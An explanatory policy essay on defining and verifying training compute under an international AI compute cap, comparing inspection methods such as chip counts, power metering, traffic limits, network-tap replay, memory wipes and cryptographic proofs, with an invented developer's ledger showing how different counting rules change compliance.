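Some improvements add hardly anything to any count of training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors mention Claude Code, in which Anthropic connected an existing model to programming tools and made it a far better coding assistant without further training. They also mention Kimi K2, whose developers had models invent practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. The number of tokens in such an environment is a poor measure of how much another model can learn from it.

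This weakens the case for a broad rule, because counting the extra categories adds FLOP to the total without making the FLOP comparable. It doesn't justify a narrow rule either, because a category's share of compute is a poor measure of its importance. Negotiators cannot safely leave out data generation or rollouts just because they make up 5% of the total.

One response would be to weight each type of compute by how much it improves the model. Pistillo and Villalobos come close to this when they suggest a threshold ten times lower for models that learned from a teacher model. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, those models would be limited to 10^23. But the tenfold figure is the top of a range, so it would penalize a developer whose teacher model had helped only a little. A weight for reasoning training would be even harder to set, because the benefit may depend on the strength of the starting model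 and of the reward model, and Epoch AI and its co-writers say that researchers understand these interactions poorly. Each side in a treaty would also want a low weight on whatever its own developers did best, and the evidence for a fair weight would often be a trade secret.

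## What inspectors can confirm, line by line

Inspectors can measure how much computing a building does far more easily than they can find out its purpose. To fill in a ledger, they need to know how much chip time there was, whether it went to training or inference, which model ran, and where the output went. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and the origin of training data among what states can verify now or could soon. Later research supports this for the amount of compute and partly for the division between training and inference, but much less for the origin of training data.

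### Chip counts and seals

The least intrusive check, which needs no new technology, is to compare the chips in a building with the register. Inspectors read serial numbers, seal the racks, and return later to see whether anyone has added or removed anything. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours elapsed gives an upper limit on the chip-time total. The operator reveals how many chips it has and where they are, but nothing about its models.

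Inspectors do not have to open every server. If a share p of the servers differs from the register, a random sample of n servers will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper MIRI published in June 2026, gives results for several sample sizes. If 300 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the servers differ. After 3,000 clean checks, the figure is 0.1%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the building, so sampling also makes some of the more expensive methods affordable.

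Seals alone are not enough. Cankaya does not expect anyone to solve the problem of tampering by a capable state soon, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware constantly.

The bigger weakness is chips that inspectors never find. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden weapons such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. Its author thinks chips are probably easier to track than missiles, but allows for a developer hiding 5% of its compute.

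A lower estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) introduces as a best guess at how humanity should handle superintelligence. Plan A estimates that China could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started diverting chips a year before a deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. In July 2026, the median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for detection, was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. Under a cap as low as MIRI's, hidden chips could therefore matter more than any choice of definition.

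### Power and heat

A meter on the power supply or cooling system shows whether the chips are working and roughly how hard. Inspectors can supply the meter themselves, so they do not have to trust what the chips report. Its readings improve the chip-time total, which is too high if inspectors assume the chips ran at peak speed. For example, if a building drew a third of its full power all year, its chips cannot have been running at peak speed.

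Power use is only a rough guide to FLOP. When a model generates text, its chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory, and they still use electricity while they wait. Two data centers that used the same amount of electricity could have performed quite different numbers of operations.

The pattern of power draw over time gives some clues about the type of work. Customer demand rises and falls during the day, while a training run tends to keep its chips busy around the clock, but so does a large batch of data generation. The operator also chooses the software, which influences the power draw, so if a government has decided to cheat, a trace that looks like inference is weak evidence that no training took place. Meters show how busy a company is, which its competitors would like to know, but not parameters or text.

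### Traffic between racks

Large training runs need fast connections because the chips have to share their results. Each group of chips processes different text and calculates a set of changes to the parameters. The groups then combine their changes before the next step, so that every copy of the model stays the same. Each set contains one number per parameter. For the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, that is a terabyte at two bytes per number. By comparison, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about four kilobytes.

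| Speed of the link | Time to send a terabyte of parameter changes | Time to send a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s, a fast connection between racks | 2.5 seconds | 10 nanoseconds |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 0.04 seconds |

A training run repeats this exchange thousands of times, so the slower links would make it too slow to be practical, but a person waiting for an answer wouldn't notice the difference.

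The lowest traffic limit inspectors could set depends on how much traffic inference needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its estimate on the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google processed in late 2025, which the author assumes took about 3 million H100-equivalents. A rack of 100 would then process about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 KB of text, each second. The post suggests a limit of 100 KB/s for each rack. A less strict proposal sets the limit at 10 MB/s, assuming that inference needs a few megabytes a second. Services that handle video would need more than either limit allows.

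Inspectors could measure the traffic, but most proposals would restrict it physically. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and limit the slower one that carries prompts and answers. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes small groups of chips, called pods, each with a device that throttles its outside traffic. A router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it harder for the pods to cooperate on training. Nobody has to read the traffic, so the operator reveals almost nothing.

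The speed limits in these proposals come mostly from calculation. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments on AI chips to test whether a limit can block training while still allowing inference. Researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, but there is little public evidence on how well these work for the largest models. A traffic limit would probably slow undeclared training a great deal, but nobody can yet reliably estimate by how much.

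None of this helps much with rollouts and generated data, because in both cases the model receives text and sends back text, just as it does for a customer. According to the forum post, much of reinforcement learning consists of generating and scoring rollouts, so limits on communication restrict it less than they restrict pre-training.

Rollouts do leave one extra trace in network traffic. The model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so the servers that generate rollouts need new parameters every few minutes. These repeated terabyte transfers would stand out from the text the servers otherwise send and receive. But a finished model that spends a month writing training data needs its parameters delivered only once, and after that its traffic looks like that of a model serving users.

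### What the chips report about themselves

Chips already record their utilization, memory use, clock speed and temperature, and software can use this telemetry to classify the work. In a demonstration that Cankaya describes, Hausenloy and Li used an AI inspector built on Anthropic's Claude to judge from such data whether chips were training a model or generating text with one, and how large the model was. This could make routine checks cheap. But the operator controls the hardware that produces the records, so for a rival they are more like the operator's declaration than a measurement. The same is true of the operator's logs of jobs and users, though these contain much more detail about what each job was for.

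Special hardware can make such records harder to falsify. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that signs a statement of which code it ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that outsiders could use this to confirm that a particular model produced a particular output. The paper rates the method as near-term and estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. The main AI services do not yet offer it. Google and Amazon have the underlying technology but do not make it available in their services for running models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document anything similar.

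A domestic regulator might accept a chipmaker's signature, but a rival state has less reason to. If Nvidia makes the chip, China has to believe that the American government has not obtained the signing keys. Cankaya argues that neither side could resolve this by inspecting the chips, because researchers have built malicious circuits that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

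A more ambitious design adds a separate processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, with direct access to the data going in and out. It could count FLOP across many chips and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, support claims that certain operations did not take place. The design would suit a compute cap better than almost any other device, but it is still at an early stage.

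### Replaying declared work

Cankaya's proposal avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. It relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and on replay. It works like this:

1. The operator arranges its chips in pods, and the only way in or out of a pod is a cable with a tap on it.
2. Each tap turns the passing traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. A hash does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash.
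3. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to recreate it, and a list of what each stretch of traffic was.
4. Some time later, the inspectors pick hashes at random.
5. The operator puts the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside its own building.
6. Computers in that room check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same input, and compare the result with the recorded output.
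7. If the computers agree, a very short verdict leaves the room.

The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each side can watch everything that goes in and out. The tap also needs protection against tampering by either side. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that processors from both sides check each other's hashes.

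A successful replay shows that the declared model produced this output from this input, and how many FLOP that took. Inspectors could therefore estimate a whole ledger from a sample. If they replay 3,000 jobs, chosen at random in proportion to chip time, and 10% are rollouts, then rollouts very likely used between 9% and 11% of the ledger's total chip time. That is more accurate than the estimates of training compute that developers publish, but it depends on the list from step 3 correctly identifying the rollouts.

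A replay can give a slightly different result even when the operator has been honest, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how much other work they are doing, so the order can change in a replay.

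*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that Nvidia chips round predictably enough for a replay to match exactly, provided the software avoids operations in which the chips add numbers in whatever order they arrive. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact parameters, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal service. The demonstration replayed a small model, Qwen3 4B, using software not yet optimized for speed.

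Operators could also make their chips add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that this reduces performance by about 5% in its own training runs, and DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal. Either overhead would be small enough to accept under a treaty that depended on replay.

The auditing room would hold some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, including parameters, code and customers' conversations. In Cankaya's design, this data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. If the room leaked a thousand bits a second, a trillion-parameter model stored in 8 bits per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a four-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 32 seconds. Cankaya therefore wants to control leaks of even a few bits. A malicious device could reveal one bit by failing on purpose, so the parties would have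 to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests other ways to share the risk. The operator could repeat the work inside an enclosure the inspectors control, or the inspectors could repeat it inside one the operator controls. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype.

Nobody has built Cankaya's whole system, though many of its parts are ordinary products. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and record its network traffic. Cankaya wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the chips and ideally less than 1%. The biggest gap may be political. The parties would need a procedure for finding out whether a mismatch came from cheating, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Without one, replay could lead to the kind of accusation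 that a narrow count is meant to avoid.

The design also suits inference better than training. A pod of a few hundred chips can serve a model without sending much data outside. A large training run may use the whole cluster as one unit, so the taps would have to cover either the edge of the entire cluster or the very fast connections inside it. This complicates the argument that training is the easy part to check. Inspectors can already establish that a building is large enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP and that its chips were connected for training. But a method for confirming exactly what the run did from recorded traffic could take longer to develop than one for replaying answers to customers.

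Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough, and expects a check on training FLOP, or on the split between training and inference, to miss covert development. The paper's sample rules also cover which models may run and what they may do. Parties to a treaty that only caps FLOP may not need a record of every piece of work, but inspectors would find it hard to confirm the separate lines of a ledger without one.

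### Limits on the data behind each output

A related method requires less of the operator. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper by Reuter and colleagues, proposes checking that a data center's work divides into many small, independent pieces. Each piece has an input and an output below a set size and uses less than a set amount of compute. The model's parameters are fixed in advance and do not count as input.

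Ordinary inference fits this description. A million tokens of input take up about 2 megabytes, and the 500-billion-parameter model needs about 10^18 FLOP to process them. A training run on a trillion tokens depends on a million times as much data, and a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need a million times as much compute. Splitting the run into small steps does not make it fit, because each step needs the parameters as the previous step left them. For a very large model, the parameters and optimizer state (records used to decide each parameter's next change) take up 10 to 20 terabytes, about ten million times the size of the inference input.

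Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their test while performing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade it. If they are right, inspectors would not have to read the operator's code to decide whether the operator was training a model. The replay could run on the operator's own computers, so the operator would expose few secrets. The argument is new, and the parties would still have to find limits that exclude training without hindering normal service.

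Data generation would pass the same test because each worked solution is a small, independent piece of work. A batch of rollouts from a fixed version of the model would also pass. Inspectors can therefore use the test to confirm that a building did no large-scale training, which is enough for a rule that counts only parameter updates, but not to determine how much of the building's output later went into someone's training set.

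### Finding out what an output was for

To separate data generation from customer service, inspectors would have to follow the text after the model has written it. Taps would help by recording that the text existed. In the previous examples, a developer could generate 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, keep a third, and leave inspectors to guess about the rest. If the text had passed a tap, inspectors would hold hashes of all of it. A developer that had deleted the other two-thirds and could not recreate it would fail when asked for the matching data. Storing the full set would be cheap because, at four bytes per token, it takes up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks.

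In a mixed ledger, negotiators would need the high default for data generation only because they cannot see what share of the data is kept. With taps and replay, they could replace the default with a measured number of tokens from a known model. This would help less if a pod graded its own answers and sent out only the best ones, because the rest would never cross the tap. Inspectors would then have to infer the missing work from the chip time.

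The next step would be to match the recorded text with the data used in a declared training run. Software in the auditing room would have to compare the text itself, because the taps cut traffic into arbitrary pieces, so their hashes could not be matched directly to the training data. The software would also have to recognize edited or paraphrased text, which requires judgment and will sometimes produce mistakes.

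AI systems could do some of this reading. Cankaya cites Clio, which Anthropic uses to analyze conversations with Claude while showing its staff only general summaries. In a proposal called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An inspector could ask such an auditor whether a set of prompts looks like customer questions or training exercises. Nobody has shown that these auditors remain reliable when the files contain text meant to mislead them.

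Inspectors also cannot use replay to detect whether a company later decided to train on stored customer conversations. They would have to check the later training data against the old records, and both sides would need to keep those records for as long as old work counted under the agreement. The inspectors would also need access to the building where the training took place, which could be in another country.

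### Looking for work that nobody declared

Replay confirms the work on the operator's list, but the chips could also have done undeclared work. One remedy is resource accounting, in which inspectors calculate how much compute and memory the declared work should have needed and compare this with what the chips could provide. If the declared work would have used only 60% of a pod's capacity, the operator has to explain the other 40%. The unexplained share is hard to make small, because text generation often leaves more than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused even when declared work keeps the chip fully occupied. Counting memory as well as arithmetic should help.

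Another remedy is to wipe the memory at intervals, so that a hidden training run cannot build up results. The operator fills the memory with data derived from a random number, and the inspectors ask for the contents of random locations. They allow so little time that the operator can answer only if the data is in memory. If the data fills the whole memory, nothing stored there earlier can have survived.

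samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports what Amodo Design, an engineering company, found when it tried this on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up from the tests, the company estimates that wiping the working memory in one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Including 15 terabytes of disks would take over 24 hours, because disks slow down badly when someone fills them completely. The test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second and averaged about 160. Amodo Design suggests keeping the disks in a separate part of the building, which would leave the 43 minutes.

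That may still be too slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that wipes would have to happen every few minutes to be effective on their own. Alternatively, resource accounting could explain more than 95% of the computation, or replay could leave less than 0.01% of the output traffic unexplained. When the post first appeared, its author knew of no demonstration that met any of these targets, and replay prototypes at the time left about 1% unexplained. The author later became more optimistic about accounting for memory and about replay, and expected prototypes within months.

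### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator show that it ran a computation as declared, without revealing the parameters or the text. The operator produces a mathematical certificate along with the result, and inspectors can check the certificate. If the system is sound, producing a valid certificate for a false claim is practically impossible. In principle, this would expose fewer secrets than any other way of confirming which model ran, and neither side would need an auditing room.

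Proving a computation takes far longer than running it. In one small trial on tiny models, proving that a model had produced a single token took over a million times as long as producing it. The trial reproduced the chip's exact rounding, and a version that used whole numbers was about ten times faster. Cankaya cites a more efficient system, zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. By the usual formula, the processing itself takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which the same chip could do in well under a second, so the proof took thousands of times as long.

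Proving only a sample of the work makes this less of an obstacle. If a proof takes a million times as much compute as the original work and the operator sets aside 0.1% of its compute, it can prove one token in every billion. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day, and assumes zkLLM's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model. Assigning 100 of those chips to proofs would let the operator prove about 11,000 requests a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, if the compute needed for each proof kept growing with the square root of the model's size.

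It is unclear whether these figures would hold in practice. Researchers disagree about whether a proof for one token must cover all the text before it. If it must, 10,000 tokens of earlier text could add another factor of 10,000. Some systems have also contained errors that allowed false proofs to pass.

Proofs for training are less developed. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the common view that such proofs are impractical for the largest models. In their design, the operator commits to snapshots of the model during training and proves randomly chosen steps between them. They start with the pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token, because this is the simplest case and accounts for the largest share of compute.

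*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for fine-tuning, a smaller kind of training, that also cover the data. The developer commits to a dataset and to quotas for different parts of it, proves each step of the fine-tuning, and combines these proofs into one. Inspectors could use the final proof to confirm, for example, that no more than a tenth of the examples came from the part labeled as AI-written. They would still have no proof that the labels were correct, so they would have to rely on the developer's declaration about where its text came from.

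### Which means could confirm each line

Inspectors would use several of these methods together, along with interviews and whistleblowers, so that each covered some of the others' weaknesses. How much they could confirm depends partly on whether governments pay for the equipment before they need it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investment now could widen the range of agreements that are politically possible later. The middle column below assumes that someone builds taps and replay roughly as Cankaya proposes. Proofs that took less compute could replace replay there, but would leave most of the last column unchanged.

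| Line | Now: chip counts, power and traffic | With taps and replay | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-time total | Upper limit, narrowed by power readings | Closer estimate | Work on undeclared chips |
| Pre-training | That a large run took place, and its greatest possible size | FLOP and data used, once taps can cover a whole training cluster | Who or what wrote the data |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Large runs only | FLOP and data used, with the same condition | Whether a run was only for safety |
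| Rollouts | Part of total inference, with frequent parameter loading as a clue | Model version, tokens and FLOP | Answers deleted inside a pod, except by inference from chip time |
| Reward models and grading | Part of total inference | Model, tokens and FLOP | Grading inside a pod, with the same exception |
| Synthetic data generation | Part of total inference | Model, tokens and FLOP; a match with training data if both sides keep records | Heavily rewritten text |
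| Teacher models | New ones as for pre-training | Which teacher wrote or scored the text | Training compute from before the agreement, unless records survive |
| Data bought from another company | Invoices only | The same checks at the seller's building | Sellers outside the agreement |
| Discarded experiments | Part of the total | FLOP of each run | How much a run contributed to the final model |
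| Serving users | Part of total inference | Model, tokens and FLOP | Whether someone will train on the conversations later |

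## One developer's year counted under each definition

The developer in this example is invented, and so are its figures. An agreement caps each model at 10^26 FLOP, the level to which Erben and colleagues suggest raising the AI Act's reporting threshold. The developer has one facility with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them for a year at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 126 × 10^25 FLOP

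From here on, compute figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP unless stated otherwise, so the year's total is 126 and the cap is 10.

The developer makes one new model during the year. Pre-training takes 6, enough to train the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on 20 trillion tokens. A teacher model, which took 4 to train, uses 1.5 to generate 15 trillion tokens of training text, and the developer keeps a third of them. Reinforcement learning takes 4 for rollouts and 1 for updates. Discarded experiments take 5, and serving users takes the remaining 104.5.

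| Line | Parameter updates only | Inclusion test | Causal graph | Everything expended | Chip-time total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rollouts | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discarded experiments | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Serving users | – | – | – | – | 104.5 |
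| **Count** | **7** | **11** | **16.5** | **21.5** | **126** |
| **Within the cap of 10?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **No** | **No** |

### Why the counts differ

A rule that counts only parameter updates includes pre-training and the updates from reinforcement learning. Training the teacher and running the experiments also changed parameters, but in other models, so the cap applies to each of those runs separately. None of them comes near the cap of 10, and the main model's total is 3 below it, so the developer complies.

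The inclusion test in *Training Compute Thresholds* counts the rollouts because they depend on the model's current state, which brings the total to 11. It excludes the teacher's training, the experiments, and the teacher's text, which another developer could reuse. The rollouts are 36% of the total, more than the study's 20% allowance for minor activities. A narrow rule that treated rollouts as part of the training run would also give 11, so the developer's compliance could depend on the sentence missing from the MIRI draft.

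A count of 11 is also close enough to the cap that ordinary measurement error could change whether the developer complies. If the hardware estimate is 11 and the model-size estimate is 7.9, a typical gap, Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean, 9.3, which is under the cap.

The causal graph in Aguirre's *Appendixes* adds the teacher's text and the compute that trained the teacher. It leaves out the experiments only because employees chose to discard them. If a program had discarded them, the count would arguably be 21.5, the same as under the rule that Casper and colleagues propose. Their rule counts all the compute the developer used on the project, and its exemption for safety work covers none of these items.

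21.5 is probably low for a real company. The final model's own training and rollouts account for 11 of it, or about half, but final runs took a much smaller share of spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. If that 11 were a fifth of the project's FLOP, the count under this rule would be 55.

The chip-time total includes chip time used by customers, so the developer could comply with a cap of 10 only by switching off about 92% of its chips. But inspectors would not need to know what any chip was doing.

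Negotiators would set different caps for different definitions. A cap of 22 on all compute used would allow this developer's year, as would a cap of 10 on parameter updates. A broad rule is therefore not necessarily stricter than a narrow one, but its relative effect depends on how a developer divides its work. A developer that ran no experiments and trained no teacher model could put far more compute into pre-training under the broad cap of 22 than under the narrow cap of 10.

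Over time, the choice of definition also matters less than regularly revising the cap. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The developer's total compute is about three times the compute it used to update parameters, so one year of that trend would make about as much difference as switching from the broader definition to the narrower one.

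### Subtracting declared work from the total

If the parties choose the narrow rule, inspectors can check the count of 7 by estimating the facility's total compute from its chips, confirming the declared work, and subtracting it to see whether enough compute is left for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. Another 3 of training would bring the model to its limit. That is 2.4% of the facility's total, so inspectors have to account for all the rest.

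They do not know the total nearly that well. If utilization is somewhere between 35% and 45%, the total could be anywhere from 110 to 142, an uncertainty of about 16 either way, which is more than the whole cap. To reduce that uncertainty to 3, they would have to know the average utilization to within one percentage point. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

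One of their methods avoids measuring utilization by assuming that the declared work ran efficiently. Inspectors count the hours the chips were active, subtract the hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared work, and ask about the rest. In this example, the chips were active for 876 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 50% utilization, the declared work accounts for only 701 million. The other 175 million would have been enough to train three more models at the cap. The developer is honest, but because it ran its chips at 40% utilization, it cannot account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

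A lower assumption leaves room for undeclared work. If inspectors assume 40% efficiency and the developer secretly achieves 45%, it can do 16 units of undeclared work while its declared work appears to fill every chip-hour. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest monitoring physical signs such as power draw, which might change if an operator found a faster method.

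Alternatively, inspectors could estimate the chips' operations from physical measurements, but they would have to allow for recomputation. The training lines in this ledger, including the teacher and the experiments, add up to 16. If the developer calculated them with the usual formula and its chips repeated every forward pass, the chips performed about 21.3. The extra 5.3 is legitimate work, but it exceeds the developer's headroom.

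Power readings alone are also too imprecise. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work power readings could fail to rule out. Even under their tightest restrictions, with inspectors re-running the declared work, the readings could not rule out hidden work using up to 5.9% of the hardware's peak capacity. The same share of this facility's capacity would be 18.6, nearly twice the cap.

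Even if inspectors knew the exact total, they would have to confirm at least 97% of the compute declared as serving users to rule out a breach. If they can confirm only 95%, about 5.2 is unaccounted for. All of it may have gone to customers, but if it went to undeclared training of the new model, the true count is 12.2 instead of 7.

The problem would also arise if customers used well below the 83% of compute they use here. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, a company that is slowing its research uses 51% of its compute to serve customers. At this facility, that would be 64, and 5% of it would be 3.2, slightly more than the headroom. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope robust auditing could achieve would be 7.6 if it applied to the whole facility, which is more than the entire narrow count.

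If replaying 300 randomly chosen pieces of serving work turned up no discrepancies, the unconfirmed share in this ledger would probably fall to about 1 or less. Inspectors would still have to establish that the chips had done nothing besides the recorded work.

Subtraction is more useful for ruling out an entire secret model. A new model that broke the cap would need more than 10, or about 8% of the facility's work, so a gap of 5.2 would be too small to train one in a single year. This assumes that inspectors know the total, since an uncertainty of 16 could hide such a model. Adding to a model that is already close to the cap takes much less compute, and a developer could use two years of such gaps to train a whole model.

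Inspectors would also have to decide how to respond to a gap that appears every year even when the developer is honest. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous findings, including asking for clarification, investigating more closely and, in extreme cases, switching off the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a one-week shutdown of this facility would waste about $34 million of computing and leave its customers without service. Shutting it down over every 5% gap would impose these losses on an honest developer, but if inspectors never did so, a developer could use the gap without much risk.

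### The same developer without customers

Now suppose the developer serves its customers from other buildings, whose connections are too slow for large training runs. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule about development alone doesn't require inspectors to check everything the serving chips do, as long as they can establish that those chips aren't used for development. The lines other than serving add up to 21.5, which takes about 17,000 chips at 40% utilization.

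| | One facility for everything | Research facility only |
|---|---|---|
| Total at 40% utilization | 126 | 21.5 |
| Total at 35% to 45% | 110 to 142 | 18.8 to 24.2 |
| Uncertainty either way | 16 | 2.7 |
| Headroom under the narrow count | 3 | 3 |

Subtraction now works, but only by a small margin. If inspectors confirm all the declared work, the chips could have done at most another 2.7, which would bring the new model to 9.7, just under the cap. If inspectors fail to confirm 5% of the work outside the narrow count, the highest possible figure rises by 0.7 to 10.4, which is over the cap.

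Inspectors would have an easier job under the rule that counts everything expended. The research facility makes only one finished model, so the facility's total compute is that model's count. Even the lowest estimate, 18.8, is well above the cap, so inspectors could prove a breach without distinguishing pre-training from experiments. Under the narrow rule, a developer could continue training from a supposedly discarded model and leave the earlier run out of the count, and inspectors could not detect this from the total.

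The total also misses work that the developer moves to the serving buildings, such as generating the synthetic data and perhaps the rollouts, which together take 5.5. Moving both would lower the research facility's total to 16, even though making the model took the same work. The 5.5 would be only 5% of the total in the serving buildings, so inspectors who could not confirm 5% of the work there might miss it.

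The parties could instead limit the number of chips in the research facility. About 3,170 chips could not exceed 10 in a year even at peak speed, so inspectors would not need to measure utilization. But an honest developer running them at 40% utilization would get only 4. If the parties assumed that nobody could exceed 45% utilization, they could allow about 7,050 chips, which would give the same developer 8.9. Either limit would cover everything run in the facility, including experiments and the training of any teacher model there.

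### Moving 3 from pre-training to synthetic data

The developer at the original facility could halve its pre-training from 6 to 3 by training on 10 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and use the 3 it saves to have the teacher write 45 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It would still keep 5 trillion tokens, but they would be the best ninth of the text instead of the best third. The effect on the count is certain, although nobody knows whether the model would be as good.

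| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 7 | 4 |
| Inclusion test | 11 | 8 |
| Causal graph | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Everything expended | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Chip-time total | 126 | 126 |

Under the narrow rule, the developer's headroom doubles from 3 to 6, all of which it could use for more training. Under the inclusion test, the developer goes from breaching the cap to complying with it, although its chips have done the same amount of work. The other three counts do not change, because they include both lines.

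Parties that wanted to keep the narrow rule could respond by counting declared synthetic data, adding a default figure for it, or lowering the cap. The last column shows how much compute each response would leave for an honest developer that had moved none of its compute outside the count.

| Response | Cap | Count before | Count after | Honest developer's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
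| Declaration, if truthful | 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Default formula, assuming one token in ten kept | 10 | 12 | 9 | None; 2 over the cap |
| Lower cap | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

If declarations are truthful, the developer gains nothing by moving the work, because the count is 8.5 either way. The honest developer gives up 1.5 of its headroom and has to keep records of its data generation. A dishonest one could move the 3 and still declare only 1.5 for synthetic data, for a count of 5.5. To make its ledger match the facility's total, it could record the missing 3 as compute used to serve users. That would raise the serving line by about 3%, which is less than the 5% that inspectors cannot confirm.

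The default formula does not depend on the developer's honesty about discarded text. It assigns 5 both times because the developer kept 5 trillion tokens each time. Before the move, this puts the honest developer over the cap, although it used only 1.5. It can bring its count down to 8.5 by showing that it kept a third of the text. If inspectors reject its records, it has to cut pre-training from 6 to 4. The developer still gains from the move under the default, because its count falls from 12 to 9 when pre-training shrinks.

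The parties could lower the cap from 10 to 7 without inspecting the data, but this would mainly hurt the developer that moved nothing, which would lose all its headroom. The developer that moved 3 would still have 3 left, the same as it had under the old cap before the move. If both then trained up to the new cap, the first would have used a total of 8.5 on parameter updates and synthetic data, and the second 11.5. To leave the second with no headroom, the parties would have to lower the cap to 4, and the first would have to halve its pre-training even though it had not tried to avoid the cap.
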